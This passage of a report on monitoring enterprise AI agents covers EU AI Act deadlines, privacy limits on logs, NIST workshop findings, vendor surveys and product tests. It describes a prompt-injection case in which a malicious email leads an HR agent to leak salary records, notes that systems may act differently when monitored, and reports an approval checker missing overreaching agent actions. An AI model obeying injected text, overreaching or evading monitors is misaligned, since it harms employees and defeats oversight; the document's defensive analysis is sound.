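| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for the uses in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
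| New systems covered by Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

How existing systems are treated could cause disputes over agents, because their models, tools and instructions change often. Rewording one instruction probably wouldn't count as a significant change to the design, but giving a recruitment agent the power to reject applicants might. A company that expects to keep such an agent beyond 2027 would be wise to build proper logging now.

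### Privacy and employment limits

Monitoring agents more closely also means monitoring their users more closely. The human-resources agent's traces could show who asked about sick leave, how often and in what words. If the security team routinely reads these traces, it will learn things about colleagues that it doesn't need to know.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where EU or national law provides otherwise, and the European Commission's text mentions data protection law in particular. That law generally requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. It covers any log that identifies an employee, whether or not the agent is high-risk. A company therefore can't justify keeping every conversation indefinitely just because one might help an investigation.

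Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. They must follow national rules on how to do this, so a company with offices in several countries may need several procedures. Where data protection law requires an impact assessment, the deployer must use the information the provider supplies about the system.

Privacy can also prevent suppliers from sharing evidence. In their NIST report, Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Promises to business customers may block sharing too. Removing names doesn't always solve the problem, because the times and details of an agent's actions can reveal who was using it.

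Even lawful monitoring can lose employees' trust. Markovic recounts that a doctor at the hospital group Houston Methodist assumed an AI project meant the leadership was reading his messages. The leadership wasn't, but staff needed a year of experience with the system before they trusted it to look for patterns across the organisation and leave personal content alone. Executives in AWS's interviews recommended studying groups instead of individuals and removing identities from sensitive records.

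Security teams can follow that advice for routine statistics, such as the average number of files an agent opens, but to investigate the salary attack they have to know whose request was involved and whose records left the company. If the company stores the text of conversations separately from the trace, it can require a second person's approval before anyone opens a conversation.

### What practitioners told NIST

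NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) describes what practitioners find difficult about monitoring AI.

CAISI held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 invited outside experts and one with 157 participants in a NIST consortium. Rao and colleagues report about 200 outside experts and more than 250 attendees in total, although the figures for the three sessions add up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers, all released by June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the comments and extracts by theme, with security as one of six kinds of monitoring.

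This method is good for finding problems, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The participants had an interest in monitoring, and their quotations come from notes rather than recordings. Products have also changed since then. For example, AWS's platform for running agents became generally available only in October 2025 (S&P Global, 2026). But NIST doesn't sell monitoring software, so its report is a useful check on commercial surveys.

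Participants repeatedly mentioned missing standards. They said it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do when a monitor found something unusual. One asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" For example, if an agent reveals a salary after reading a malicious email, the company may need to tell the model's developer, the harness's supplier or both, and each may have a separate reporting process.

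Participants also had difficulty collecting logs scattered across distributed systems. According to a paper in the review, communication delays make it impossible to capture every agent's state at the same instant, so an investigator may have to infer the order of events.

Even with perfect logs of its own, a company may know little about its suppliers' systems. One participant complained of being unable to see what outside applications would do with the organisation's data. Staff who use AI through personal accounts or devices create a similar gap. Better software for joining logs would not help with either, because the company doesn't have the records to join.

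Participants also described monitoring as expensive, particularly for long agent tasks, so some organisations may avoid it. Human review adds to the cost, and qualified people are hard to hire. One participant warned that a shortage of experts could produce "blind spots and overconfidence". Such overconfidence could skew survey results, because an organisation that doesn't know what it is missing may report that its monitoring works well.

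Rao and colleagues list only one barrier specific to security: a system may behave differently when it detects monitoring. They placed other problems that affect security, such as incident reporting, under general headings because those problems affect every kind of monitoring.

One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Under NIST's 2011 definition, monitoring is continuous if it happens often enough to support decisions, but nobody at the workshops offered an agreed frequency for AI systems. Participants also asked who should do the monitoring and who could act on the findings.

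### The Splunk and AWS surveys

Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering. "Observability" means working out what is happening inside a system from the data it produces.

In the survey reported by Palmer (2026) in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, 38% of respondents said their organisation had not clearly defined who owned and was accountable for monitoring AI. For 42%, the main difficulty in observing AI was that another team was responsible for it. While 85% considered visibility into AI hallucinations (invented answers) important, only 58% said their organisation could monitor for them effectively.

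Who answered and what Splunk asked create more uncertainty than the margin of error, which would be about two percentage points for the 38% if the respondents were a random sample. Operations staff and engineers may not know what a separate security team monitors. Hallucinations are mainly a quality problem, so the 58% is weak evidence of how many organisations could detect a prompt injection.

Published summaries paraphrase the survey questions, and small differences in wording change what the results mean. Splunk states that 86% reported faster detection of problems "due to agentic AI", whereas Palmer attributes the improvement to deploying AI, which could include better alerting software that uses no agents. Palmer also reports that 14% said agents had made problems harder to detect and resolve. The two figures add up to 100%, leaving no room for respondents who saw no change. Either the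 survey offered no neutral answer or the summaries combined some answers.

The survey also supports the complaints about cost at NIST's workshops. *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability* (Dubie, 2026) reports that 57% of organisations spent more on observability than on the infrastructure they were observing. This figure covers monitoring in general, so it doesn't show how much of the cost comes from agents.

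Splunk has a clear interest in these findings, because a survey that finds widespread gaps in monitoring helps its parent company, Cisco, sell Splunk. In *Cisco CEO* (Narcisi, 2026), Cisco executives promote Splunk as a "must-have" for companies that use agents. The survey answers may still be accurate, but the sponsor chose the questions and which results to emphasise.

Other sellers publish similar research. Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026) surveyed 300 IT and engineering decision-makers with the research firm ETR. Over the past year, 78% had increased their spending on observability, and 52% were comfortable letting AI fully resolve incidents on its own. In Splunk's survey, 83% of respondents were concerned about agents' unintended consequences. The comfort and the concern are compatible, since people can worry about agents and still want to use them, but either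 figure quoted alone would give a very different impression.

Markovic describes *Reimagine 2026*, a study by AWS, which sells cloud services and a platform for agents. The study is based on confidential interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, held over nine months, with 154 executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries. The interviews help explain why staff avoid slow approval processes, but they are not useful for estimating how many organisations have this problem.

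The same report cites a survey of European businesses that AWS commissioned from the research company Strand Partners. Only 24% had a documented approach to responsible AI use, and 10% had a strategy for governing their data. These answers depend less on opinion than a rating of "effective" monitoring does, because a document either exists or doesn't. But a written policy doesn't show that anyone checks an agent's actions.

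AWS reports that 94% of organisations expect autonomous agents to be making business-critical decisions by 2030, but only one in four is confident that its current security can support autonomous AI. Both figures reflect respondents' views and do not measure actual practice. The Five Eyes advice is to keep agents to low-risk tasks, which is far from what most of these organisations expect.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, AWS also surveyed 2,800 people who make decisions about technology and security, and about one in three organisations already used agents for work such as identity management, threat monitoring and incident response. Some companies therefore need to monitor their security agents as well as their other systems.

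A survey's data can also be older than its title suggests. Splunk's separate *2026 CISO Report* is based on a survey of 650 security chiefs carried out in July and August 2025, according to Cisco, so a buyer who reads it in December 2026 is seeing answers more than a year old.

The finding about unclear ownership is more credible than most of these results, because respondents had little reason to invent a failing in their own organisation and NIST's participants raised the same problem independently. Unclear ownership is therefore probably common, but the surveys don't support a precise estimate of how common it is, or of what share of agents' actions organisations monitor.

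### What products promise and what tests show

Companies can buy several kinds of product to close these gaps. Observability platforms collect and display traces. In *Splunk Observability Update (Q1 2026)*, Li (2026) announces tools for monitoring the performance, quality, cost and security risks of AI applications. Agent platforms also run the agents. AWS's AgentCore, for example, combines identity, authorisation, audit records and policy controls, and S&P Global thinks this combination makes agents more viable in regulated work. Other products mainly check requests at a gateway or assess whether an action is dangerous.

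Research on each type gives buyers reasons for caution:

| Product type | What it offers | What tests have found |
|---|---|---|
| Observability platform | A connected view of agents' activity and risks | In a simulation that Splunk's own researchers designed to break traces apart, missing identifiers often made it impossible to group an agent's actions by request |
| Agent platform or toolkit | Built-in identity and permission controls | Three toolkits limited which tools an agent could use but did not check payees or amounts by default |
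| Gateway or harness monitor | A record of requests and the chance to block them | A gateway and harness together checked seven of guardscope's 15 test actions |
| Automatic approval | Fewer interruptions and protection from dangerous actions | Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of overreaching actions in Anthropic's test and 81% in an outside test with deliberately vague requests |

These results can't be used to rank the products on sale, because none of the studies tested AgentCore or Splunk's new monitoring tools, and Anthropic has since changed its checker.

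Analysts have commented on some of the untested products. Forrester thinks AgentCore's policies need broader integration before they can govern a large company's agents. Bain, a consultancy, advises executives to invest in people and processes until suppliers' tools for monitoring and auditing agents mature. Both judgements are plausible, but an assessment of a product announcement can't show what share of attacks the product would detect.

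At NIST's workshops, one participant asked whether commercial monitoring tools were available and whether anyone had assessed them, which suggests that buyers want such assessments. METR's 2026 reviews found gaps in monitoring even at leading AI developers, so expertise and money don't guarantee good monitoring.

A company can learn a good deal from a short trial. It could connect the product to the test copy of the human-resources agent and run the salary attack twice, once through the approved email tool and once through a script that bypasses the gateway. The team would check whether the product recorded the malicious email, all forty file reads and the outgoing message, and whether an alert arrived in time to stop the message. It should repeat the trial with ordinary leave requests and the annual pay review to count false alarms.
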